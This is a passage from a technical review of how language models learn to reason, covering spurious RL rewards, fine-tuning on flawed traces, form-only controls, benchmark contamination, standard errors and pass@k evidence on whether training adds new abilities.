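The effect of random rewards is harder to explain, since on average they push equally toward and away from any habit. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. A 20% limit lets a token with a probability of 0.5 rise to 0.6, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, so clipping may favor what the model already tends to write. When they turned clipping off, they saw no reliable gain.

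Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs with the same model, and scores often rose without it and sometimes fell with it. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it makes fewer wrong attempts that could be rewarded by chance. But in their equations, random rewards give correct attempts no advantage on average, however strong the model is. The argument may therefore explain why strong models train more steadily, but not why they improve.

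Some of the gain may have come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers, including this one, with official and standardized results, and argued that better prompting should be the minimum baseline. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen's base models scored much lower with the official chat template, and that much of the apparent gain from RL only restored the score they had without it. They also attribute part of the gain to test questions that leaked into Qwen's pretraining data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only training with correct rewards gave steady improvement.

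But leaks can't explain every case. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used synthetic problems to compare two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and the other from shortly after the developers switched to more selective, task-focused data. Both versions trained on the same attempts with the same coin tosses. When the later version had written the attempts, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Everything else was the same, so the difference must come from what each model was ready to learn.

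Gains varied widely between runs. In one run, the later version went from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain across the 16 runs in that group was only 4.5 points. Random rewards are therefore a poor way to train a model, and a developer needs correct answers to find the best of the 16 runs.

Another experiment by Mao and colleagues helps explain how eight wrong sums could be useful. They replaced every practice question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer after "####". In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Apparently, practicing the form of an answer can be enough to bring out arithmetic that OLMo-2 had already learned. Misra and colleagues used a smaller model from the same family on similar problems, so their recovery may also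 depend on what the model had already learned.

These results also cast doubt on the idea that RL tolerates a bad checker. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on MATH500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, against 76% with no errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so the tolerance may come more from Qwen than from RL. The task also matters, since *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped a Llama model, but only on two kinds of logic puzzle.

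### When to train on traces before RL

Superficial SFT is a useful first stage when a model can already solve some of the problems but does not present its answers in a way the checker accepts. A few short examples and a handful of updates may be enough, and mistakes in the examples may do little harm. That is no reason to prefer wrong examples, and the answers used to compute the RL reward must be correct.

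Fine-tuning on a small set of traces before RL is a handicap when the model already has a workable format, especially if the traces are long and training stops while responses are still too long. The model loses accuracy, and much of RL then goes to regaining it. The developer can avoid this by training on the traces until responses shorten and accuracy recovers, or by starting RL from the original model.

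A small trial before RL can help the developer decide whether to start from the model with or without SFT. The developer can sample eight attempts at each practice problem from both versions, using the token limit planned for RL, then measure the share of attempts that finish and the share of problems with both right and wrong attempts, since only those problems produce a learning signal. Misra and colleagues' worst starting model would have failed this test and still recovered, so a poor result is a reason to try a short RL run from both versions before discarding either.

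If neither version ever solves the hard problems, more examples of layout are unlikely to help. The training data would need traces that show methods the model lacks, or easier problems that lead up to the hard ones. The chemistry laboratory could spend its small budget for expert solutions on the questions that every attempt gets wrong.

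## How much of a gain comes from form alone

Suppose the chemistry laboratory now has a trace from a stronger model for each of its 800 questions, and every trace ends in the right answer. The laboratory fine-tunes a model on these traces, and the model's score on 400 other questions rises from 46% to 58%. Part of that gain may come from chemistry the model learned, and the rest from form, because the model now writes out its working, finishes its responses and puts the answer where the grader looks for it.

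A form-only control can help separate the two. It is a second copy of the model, trained in the same way on traces that keep the layout, length and phrases of the originals but have their content removed, scrambled or made wrong. With *S* for a score on the same test:

$$S_{\text{tuned}} - S_{\text{base}} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{control}} - S_{\text{base}})}_{\text{gain from form}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{tuned}} - S_{\text{control}})}_{\text{gain from content}}$$

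The last bracket does not include the base model's score, which helps because base scores often come out too low and make any kind of training look good.

### The check, step by step

1. Choose a prompt, a sampling temperature, a token limit and a tool for extracting the final answer, and keep them the same for the tuned model and the controls. Try a few prompts on the base model and keep its best score.
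2. Test whether the models have seen the test questions before.
3. Train one form-only control, or preferably two, with the same number of traces, tokens and passes as the real run.
4. Run the test several times per model with different random seeds.
5. Subtract the control's score from the tuned model's, and compare the remainder with its standard error.

The choice of answer-extraction tool can create or hide a gain by itself. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Open Thoughts*, trained two models on differently filtered versions of one collection of traces and scored both with two extraction tools. On MATH500, the first model scored 84% and the second 55% with one tool, but 89% and 82% with the other. Prompts can matter as much. When the researchers removed the system prompt (the standing instruction before the question) from a small Nemotron model, its MATH500 score stayed at 89% but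 its GPQA score fell from 56% to 23%.

Using the same prompt for every model can be unfair. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that instruction-tuned models did best with their own chat template, the markup that separates the user's text from the model's. Some base models do better without one. The tuned model and its controls can share a prompt because they have learned the same layout, but the base model should get whichever prompt format works best for it.

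It is hard to design a control that isolates the effect of form, because no alteration to the traces removes only their content. Traces that end in wrong answers usually contain many correct steps, so a control trained on them overestimates the gain from form. Swapping traces between questions can underestimate it, because this teaches the model that the reasoning is unrelated to the question, which may do more harm than leaving the content out. Training one control of each kind gives a rough range for the gain from form.

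Length needs matching too, since Fan and colleagues lost many of their longest traces when they kept only those with right answers.

### Ten examples and a gain of 26 points

In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only ten examples for each benchmark. They chose problems similar to the benchmark's and had the instruction-tuned version of the same model write ordinary step-by-step solutions. They trained for 20 passes over these examples, then repeated the training with several kinds of damaged example. The benchmarks were MATH500, GSM8K, CollegeMath (university mathematics), OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) and questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam. All scores are percentages.

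| Ten training examples | MATH500 | CollegeMath | OlympiadBench | GSM8K | Gaokao | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.2 | 21.6 | 16.1 | 59.4 | 37.5 | 37.8 |
| Correct solutions | 81.2 | 47.9 | 38.8 | 84.2 | 68.1 | 64.0 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 79.2 | 44.6 | 37.8 | 88.2 | 63.1 | 62.6 |
| Steps out of order | 69.8 | 21.8 | 29.5 | 83.6 | 57.1 | 52.4 |
| Garbled characters in the text | 64.4 | 28.2 | 25.9 | 80.1 | 59.5 | 51.6 |
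| Mismatched solutions | 48.4 | 45.1 | 24.3 | 67.6 | 48.3 | 46.7 |
| Answers alone | 16.8 | 8.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 8.3 |

Fine-tuning on solutions with wrong answers gave 94% of the average gain from fine-tuning on correct ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from matching the expected format, and that the model has not become better at reasoning.

Correct content seems to have helped a little. The researchers repeated the run with correct solutions on five random sets of ten. The average on GSM8K was 89.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the 84.2% in the table is unusually low. The run with wrong answers scored 1.7 to 3.7 points below the five-run averages on all four benchmarks used in the repeats. The repeats covered only correct solutions, so the scores for damaged examples are less certain.

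The reported total gain is probably too large, because the base model's scores are low and not entirely consistent. A second table in the paper lists the base model's CollegeMath score as 37.5% instead of 21.6%, which would cut the gain there from 26 points to 10. The first table lists 37.5% for the Gaokao, so one of the figures may be a copying error. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same base model at 64.3% on MATH500 and 29.0% on OlympiadBench, 10 and 13 points above Yang and colleagues' figures. The small gap between right and wrong answers doesn't depend on the base score.

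Training on mismatched solutions, in which the reasoning did not fit the answer, more than doubled the CollegeMath score in the first table but lowered the MATH500 score by almost six points. On average, it kept only 34% of the full gain. Form therefore accounts for between about a third and nearly all of the gain, depending on the control.

Even the higher figure would not show that the model can't reason. Ten solutions can't teach enough mathematics to raise a MATH500 score from 54% to 81%, so nearly all of the ability must have come from pretraining. The experiment shows that the content of the ten examples mattered little, but not whether the model solved the test problems by reasoning, remembering or both. The run on answers alone suggests that the format matters, because a model that stopped writing steps solved hardly anything. The damage may depend on how the examples were formatted,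 though, as Twist and colleagues found with reasoning models.

### Which form, and for which model

If any orderly solution could bring out the ability, the choice of teacher would hardly matter. Yang and colleagues tested six teachers, each supplying ten well-formatted solutions with correct answers. The base model averaged 34.5% on these five benchmarks and a sixth, Omni-MATH.

| Teacher | Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training |
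|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 52.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.1% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 30.4% |

Training on traces from three of the teachers made the student worse, and one of those teachers was by far the strongest reasoner. So "format" must mean something narrower than numbered steps and a boxed answer. It seems closer to the writing style of the student's own model family, which fits the harm that an unfamiliar style can do. A form-only control should therefore use altered traces from the same teacher as the real ones.

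More data from the best teacher did not help much. The student averaged 62.4% on four benchmarks with two examples from each of several problem sets, and 65.3% with ten from each. Larger samples, up to 2,500 from each set, gave between 63.3% and 64.2%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that copying a format soon reaches its limit. But the teacher scored only 66.8%, so with ten examples per set the student was already within 1.5 points of it. A stronger teacher with a similar style would better test whether more examples can help.

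Some models gained little or nothing. DeepSeek-Math-7B went from 9.9% to 10.2%, a 7B Mistral model from 3.7% to 3.9%, and Qwen2.5-Math-72B stayed at 59.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that weak models can't learn the format and that strong ones can already produce it. Another possibility is that training barely changed these models. DeepSeek-Math-7B had exactly the same score before and after on four of the six benchmarks, which would be unlikely if its responses had changed much. The instruction-tuned version of that model averages 37.8%, so training can improve the base model.

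### When the steps no longer follow

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, did similar experiments with long traces and a stronger starting model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, then trained fresh copies of the starting model on altered traces. They averaged scores across MATH500, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

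| Training traces | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 54.2% |
| Unaltered, with right answers | 89.2% | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong answers | 88.6% | 63.1% |
| Reflective phrases removed | 86.6% | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 85.6% | 62.0% |
| Steps shuffled | 81.8% | 56.1% |
| Steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 79.2% | 49.5% |
| Steps replaced with steps from other traces | 77.0% | 44.5% |
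| All digits replaced at random | 5.4% | 2.7% |

(The paper prints 56.7% as the untrained model's average, but its four scores average 54.2%.)

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a long trace matters far more than the content of its steps. Their experiment with digits is weaker support for this than it seems. If each digit is replaced with a random digit with probability 0.7, the right digit still appears with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, about five times the 0.07 probability of each wrong digit. A model that usually writes the most likely token can therefore still learn correct arithmetic. Only replacing every digit removes that information, and then the score collapses. But replacing every digit is also a poor test of form alone, because it trains the model to write random numbers, including in its answers.

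Structure, as Li and colleagues use the term, also involves more than form. A model can copy length and words like "wait" without solving anything, but it has to follow the argument to put steps in a sensible order. The shuffled traces are therefore closer to a form-only control than the traces with wrong answers are. They kept the length, the phrases and even the correct steps, yet training on them produced only 2 of the 12 points gained. Models trained on them began over 92% of their responses with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

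Training on examples with two thirds of the reasoning steps deleted also produced superficial reasoning. The model used reflective phrases 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, but its average score fell slightly, to 53.5%.

The smaller differences in the table need caution. AIME has 30 problems and counts for a quarter of the average, so three AIME problems account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points between training on right and wrong answers. The evidence that shuffling hurts performance is stronger, since it also makes a seven-point difference on MATH500. The conference version of the paper, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, drops the subtitle "Structure, not content, is what matters!" and describes the results more mildly.

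A low learning rate may also explain why the large models gained nothing from ten examples. Yang and colleagues trained their larger models with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights, apparently at the same low learning rate as the others. Li and colleagues used a rate about 14 times as high for LoRA and found that LoRA worked as well as full training.

### Traces written to a template

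A template can supply the form of a long trace from the start. Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, had GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, imitate DeepSeek-R1's way of working. Their prompt told it to frame the problem, explore, verify and combine its findings, and to mark each turn with a phrase such as "Wait" or "What if". They kept about 18,000 traces that reached the right answer, and compared them with an equal number from R1. They also made a version of the templated traces with wrong answers and a set with no traces at all. These are the MATH500 scores:

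| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 52.8% | 76.8% |
| Answers alone | 40.6% | 56.2% | 78.8% |
| Templated traces, wrong answers | 48.2% | 62.8% | 80.2% |
| Templated traces, right answers | 64.2% | 77.0% | 83.4% |
| R1's traces | 68.4% | 78.2% | 89.0% |

The templated traces did nearly as well as R1's for the two smaller students. But they contained substantial reasoning as well as form, because GPT-4o had solved the problems. Lippmann and Yang say that style alone is not enough, since even the traces with wrong answers contain correct reasoning before the answer. They did not train students on GPT-4o's ordinary solutions to the same problems, which would have shown how much the template added.

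Wrong answers reduced the gain much more here than in the experiment with ten examples. Training on traces with wrong answers produced only about 40% to 50% of the gain from templated traces with right answers. One reason may be the amount of training, since 18,000 traces give a model far more opportunity to learn from their errors. The source of the errors could also matter, because a trace rewritten to reach a wrong answer may contradict itself, whereas a model's own failed attempt can make sense almost to the end.

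### Removing the reflection

Guha and colleagues took reflection out of 12,000 long traces by removing expressions such as "wait" and "but wait". A student model trained on the edited traces averaged 26.3%, compared with 51.4% for one trained on the full traces. It scored 61.8% on MATH500, about nine points lower than before training. Guha and colleagues conclude that self-reflection and long reasoning are essential.

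The alteration must have removed the working along with the phrases, though, because the average trace shrank by 97%, from 11,600 tokens to about 330. Another run kept the reflection but dropped all traces longer than 2,048 tokens, and that student averaged 34.2%. It had fewer traces to learn from, which makes the two runs hard to compare, but its low score suggests that length and the amount of working matter even when the reflection stays.

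In their version, Li and colleagues used a model to find and remove only the sentences with reflective phrases, which lowered the score by about three points. Together, the two experiments suggest that reflective phrases contribute little to the gain and that much of it comes from the working around them.

In all of these studies, training on traces with mistakes still helped somewhat when most of the working was usable. Removing the working or making its steps incoherent did much more harm than the mistakes did. The studies disagree about how much form alone helps, probably in good part because they started with different models. Yang and colleagues used a base model that often failed to present a solution properly, so even disordered steps gave it more than half the gain. Li and colleagues used a model that had already learned to present its answers, so shuffled steps gave it almost nothing.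 Random rewards also helped mainly where a model had a useful habit to strengthen. A large gain from a form-only control is therefore more likely with a base model than with an instruction-tuned one.

### Questions the model has seen before

A model can also gain by recalling test questions from pretraining. To check for this, Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem and had them continue it using greedy decoding and no chat template. They measured how often a model reproduced the rest of the problem exactly, and how often it reached the right answer without seeing the whole question.

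Given partial MATH500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model in the ten-example experiment, reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced the text in 3.8% of cases and answered 2.4% correctly. In one example, Qwen was given only "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is", supplied the missing condition that 2²⁴ be a perfect *n*th power, and gave the correct answer, 7.

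The same Qwen model completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems but none from AIME 2025, and none from a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025. This contrast makes it hard to attribute the MATH500 result to clever guessing. However, a benchmark's age doesn't reliably predict how many problems the model can complete. It completed only one of the 272 problems in MinervaMath, an older benchmark. The test can also miss a leak, since a model may remember a solution but not the exact wording of the question.

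If test questions appear in the pretraining data, the base model, the tuned model and the control are all affected. Teaching the layout may help a model produce answers it has already memorized, so part of the "gain from form" can be memory. The difference between the tuned model and the control is less affected, because both can recall the same answers. A test question in the fine-tuning traces is a bigger problem, because the tuned model sees the solution while the control sees only a damaged version, which makes memorization look like a gain from content.

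To keep test questions out of the training data, Guha and colleagues discarded any training question that shared a run of 13 tokens with a test question or was at least 75% similar to one by characters. In a trial with 3,092 planted leaks, some of them reworded, the filter missed 12. It also wrongly removed 1.4% of clean questions.

### How large a difference could be chance

If a model has probability *p* of solving a question drawn at random from some large pool, the standard error of its score on *n* such questions, with one attempt at each, is

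$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 50% on 30 AIME problems, the standard error is √(0.25/30) ≈ 0.091, or about 9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 32% to 68%. Yang and colleagues left AIME out of their benchmarks for this reason.

Repeating the test removes only part of this uncertainty. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model ten times on AIME 2024 and got an average of 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The binomial formula gives a standard error of 8.3 points for a single run at that score. The standard deviation between runs is smaller because every run used the same 30 problems, so it does not include the variation that comes from which problems were on the test.

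Averaging over many attempts per problem leaves little variation between runs. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) used 32 attempts per problem and repeated the whole test with three seeds, and its AIME 2024 scores had a standard deviation of only 0.7 to 1.2 points. That is precise enough to compare two models on those 30 problems, but performance on other problems is much less certain. A model that always solves 15 of the 30 and never solves the rest would score exactly 50% every time, yet the standard error from the choice of problems would still be about 9 points.

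Evaluation setup, as well as chance, can produce spurious differences. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw AIME scores change by up to 8 points when they ran the same model on different computing clusters, and by up to 15 when they changed the temperature. They recommend at least ten seeds on small benchmarks. That advice still seems needed, since the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) warns that a three-point gain from a single run is usually noise.

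When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under uniform conditions, several reported gains from RL disappeared. The Open-RS models, for example, had been reported to beat DeepSeek's 1.5B student by 10 to 15 points on some benchmarks, but the retest found no significant improvement. Gains from SFT on traces held up much better. OpenThinker-7B scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, against 12.3% for the model it started from, and 26.0% against 7.3% on AIME 2025. These differences are too large to be noise, and a leak of the 2024 problems can't explain the gain on AIME 2025. But these comparisons had no form-only controls, so they don't show how much the content of the traces contributed.

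### The laboratory's remaining three points

The chemistry laboratory wrote its 400 test questions and never published them, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in pretraining. The laboratory also finds no overlap with the 800 training questions. As a control, it replaces each training question's reasoning trace with one of similar length from another question, then trains a fresh copy of the model with the same settings. This control scores 55%.

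| Model | Correct out of 400 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 184 | 46% |
| Form-only control | 220 | 55% |
| Tuned on the real traces | 232 | 58% |

The control recovers 9 of the 12 points without a single trace that fits its question. Only 3 points remain for the content, and the standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42 + 0.55 \times 0.45}{400}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 points. The remainder is smaller than one standard error, with a 95% range from about −4 to +10 points. The laboratory can't tell whether the chemistry in its traces helped at all, but it can't rule out a useful gain either. The 9 points from form are about 2.6 standard errors from zero, so they are probably real.

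Comparing the models question by question would give a more precise estimate of the difference, because questions that both models solve or both miss would no longer add noise. *MARO* (2026) follows this approach, which Miller recommended in 2024, together with standard errors that allow for groups of related questions. Suppose the tuned model alone solves 46 questions, the control alone solves 34, and the two agree on the other 320. The difference is still 12 questions, but its standard error is √(46 + 34 − 12²/400)/400, or 2.2 points.

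Three points would still be only 1.3 standard errors. For a three-point difference to equal two standard errors, the laboratory would need about 900 questions with this rate of disagreement, or about 2,200 without the pairing. It should also train the tuned model and the control again with new seeds, since the formula doesn't account for random variation between training runs.

The result applies to the model after SFT. Misra and colleagues found that scores after SFT can be a poor guide to accuracy after RL, so a developer who plans an RL stage should train the control with RL too. A developer who plans to stop at SFT should write more test questions before paying for more traces.

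## Whether training released an old ability or added a new one

A form-only control shows how much of a gain depends on the content of the traces, but not whether the model could solve the same problems before training. To find that out, the laboratory has to give the base model many attempts at each question and check which questions it solves.

Researchers usually save a large number of attempts, *n*, count the *c* correct ones, and estimate pass@k for each problem as

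$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the saved ones are all wrong. If a model gets 4 of 64 attempts right, its pass@1 is 4/64, or about 6%. Its pass@8 is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{60}{8}}{\binom{64}{8}} = 1 - \frac{56 \times 55 \times 54 \times 53}{64 \times 63 \times 62 \times 61} \approx 0.42$$

or 42%. The score for a whole test is the average over its problems. When *k* equals *n*, the estimator only records whether any attempt was right, so it helps to save more attempts than the largest *k* of interest.

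If the base model's score catches up with the tuned model's as *k* grows, training has mostly made old abilities more reliable. If the gap remains, the tuned model solves problems that the base model can't solve in *k* attempts.

A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. If it fails all *n* attempts, its true chance of success could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, which is nearly 5% for 64 attempts. An ability can also stay hidden through 64 attempts because the model has lost its usual style, as happened to some student models trained to copy another model's answers.

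### When the base model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made repeated sampling the standard test in this debate. For mathematics, it mainly compared Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 base models (7 to 32 billion parameters) with versions that another group had trained by RL. That group used GRPO on GSM8K and on competition problems from MATH, the collection that MATH500 comes from, and rewarded only correct answers. Both models in each pair got the same prompt without worked examples, a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 16,384 tokens.

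With one attempt per problem (*k* = 1), the RL models were ahead on all six mathematics benchmarks. The base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which has university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Two other RL models, known for their high AIME scores, started nearly 30 points ahead and also lost their lead. Tests on code and on mathematics with pictures showed the same pattern.

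Yue and colleagues trained a 7B model with RL on 2,000 olympiad problems. Its pass@1 on those problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell. Changing the RL algorithm made little difference. After training, the model solved many problems more reliably, but it no longer solved some that it had occasionally solved before.

They also argue that the base model already contains the RL model's lines of reasoning, because it assigns them a high probability. This evidence is thin, since it comes from 16 responses by each model to each of two AIME problems.

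Later work found the same thing on a smaller scale. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) isolates 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterward. When sampled 64 times per problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. The paper also reports that longer RL did add a modest reasoning gain on top of a much larger gain from formatting.

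Yue and colleagues found one clear exception, a model trained by SFT on traces. DeepSeek's 7B student scored well above Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it started from, at every *k* they tested. They conclude that the student learned new methods from its teacher, but DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, so the result is only weak evidence about what 800 examples can do.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

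With enough attempts, a model can reach an answer by luck. GPQA questions have four options, so eight random guesses include the right one 90% of the time, which makes repeated sampling nearly useless there. Even on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping *k*, the number of attempts, between 2 and 32 for this reason.

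Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Pass@k* that the base model reached a pass@k of 100% after 8,192 attempts on a set of probability problems, probably by luck, since the answers took only 30 different values. They propose reporting the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Averaged over five kinds of problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least four fifths. After GRPO, these shares rose to 22.7% and 12.0%.

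This measure removes most lucky guesses, but it tests how reliably a model solves problems rather than whether it can solve them at all. A model that solves every problem by valid reasoning, but only once in ten attempts, scores zero at τ = 0.2. A higher score after training may therefore mean only that the model has become more reliable, which nobody in this debate denies.

Checking the reasoning is a more direct way to test whether right answers were lucky. Yue and colleagues read every trace that led to a right answer on the GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one valid trace. On AIME 2024, five of six clear cases had at least one valid trace. Yue and colleagues also point out that a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and base models caught up on code as well.

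Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, automated the check and reached a different conclusion. They used the same formula, but *c* counted only attempts with a right answer and a trace that an 8B reasoning model judged accurate and complete. The model judged each trace several times. Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its RL-trained version under ordinary pass@k, but the RL-trained version stayed clearly ahead under the stricter count on AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts.

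The gap was much less apparent on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts, and there was no gain on Minerva. The judge may also have favored the RL model, since a base model that skips obvious steps could lose points for incompleteness even when its reasoning is right. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's decisions by hand, mostly on very hard problems, which makes a large bias less likely. Their result is good evidence that luck inflated the base model's AIME scores, but weaker evidence that RL taught the model anything new.

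### New abilities that the total can hide

Some RL models stay ahead of their base models at large *k*. Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, a model trained extensively with RL on mathematics and code. Its developers reported significant improvements at up to 1,024 attempts. The lead was especially persistent on a recent coding benchmark, where guessing can't explain it.

More training on the same problems doesn't necessarily have that effect. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by RL for 20 passes over about 7,500 competition problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

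They explain the fall with simple arithmetic. RL typically samples eight attempts per problem. If one of them is right, the model's chance of success is probably around 1/8, and its pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is almost exactly 1. Most of the training goes to problems like this. It can't raise their pass@256, but it does make the model's approaches less varied, and the model then becomes unable to solve some other problems.

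The number of problems a model can solve may fall even as it gains new abilities. Chen and colleagues followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and some of them became solvable early in RL. A larger number of other problems became unsolvable later. Chance would produce some movement in both directions, because a problem with a 0.3% success rate has nearly an even chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts.

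When they trained only on problems the model had not yet solved, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Their version of RL penalizes every wrong attempt, so the model can learn even when every attempt in a group fails, which it can't do with GRPO. But the gains from their finished method were small. Pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a difference of three problems, and by at most 0.4 points on the other three benchmarks.

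Fine-tuning on a few well-chosen traces may help add a new ability. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first sampled 256 attempts per training problem to find the limit of each model's ability. They picked 10 problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it never solved, then fine-tuned the model on traces a teacher wrote for them. Then they applied RL and repeated the whole cycle twice. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5.

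This result is encouraging for anyone with only a few dozen traces. However, two of the three benchmarks were AIME exams with only 30 problems each. The teacher was also told to reflect on its work and explore several paths, so the students may have gained from a more thorough style as well as from new methods. A form-only control could help separate these two effects.

*Select and Improve* (2026) supports the idea that new methods have to come from the traces. In an artificial arithmetic task, it compares models fine-tuned on forward reasoning, backward reasoning or a mixture of the two. All then went through RL on longer problems. Models fine-tuned on only one method leveled off at about 50% to 60% and never developed the other. The mixed model did better because it learned during RL which method suited which problem.

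It can also be unclear whether an ability is old or new. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. The model solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, so it will usually fail 128 attempts in a row. If training raises each step to 70%, the model solves the whole problem 17% of the time, even though it has learned no new step and the problem had looked impossible for it.

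Wang and colleagues trained models by RL only on single operations in four invented algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Success on a chain correlated with the product of the success rates of its steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96. Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability. Someone who judges by whether the model learned a new method would call it the release of an old one, and both descriptions fit the data. The useful finding for developers is that training on single steps can help models solve longer problems.

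### Large gains from a thousand traces

In early 2025, two groups showed that fine-tuning a strong model on 1,000 or fewer long reasoning traces can improve it greatly. Both fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini, and *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 from several models and human experts.

| | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
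|---|---|---|---|
| Before s1 training | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| Before LIMO training | 16.5% | 79.4% | 48.0% |
| LIMO | 57.1% | 94.8% | 66.7% |

The two "before" rows describe the same model. Muennighoff and colleagues tested it with one attempt per problem at temperature zero, while Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts on AIME at a higher temperature. These differences in testing can't explain gains this large.

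Both groups chose their problems carefully. Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,029 questions, removed those that Qwen2.5's 7B or 32B model answered correctly, and favored long traces from many fields. They kept traces with wrong answers, and their grader marked only 53.6% of the final set correct. They also made the model think longer by blocking it from stopping and adding the word "Wait", which raised its AIME score to 56.7%.

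The two groups explain their results similarly. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining exposed the model to so much reasoning that fine-tuning "just activates it". Ye and colleagues propose that a few examples are enough if the model already has the necessary knowledge and the examples show it how to apply that knowledge in a long trace.

Some of their evidence supports the view that training released an old ability. Muennighoff and colleagues found no clear improvement from training on all 59,000 traces instead of the chosen 1,000. If the model had lacked the methods it needed, the extra traces should have taught it more of them. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 traces as the newer model, and it reached only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500. The two models are the same size, but the newer one had much better mathematical data in pretraining.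 However, a model that knows more mathematics may also learn new methods faster, so this comparison doesn't rule out new ability.

Muennighoff and colleagues also sampled the starting model up to 64 times per problem and took the most common answer, but this was still less accurate than s1. That does not show that training added a new ability, because majority voting discards a right answer whenever some wrong answer is more common. Pass@64 on the same samples would have been a better test, since it counts a problem as solved if any of the 64 answers is right.

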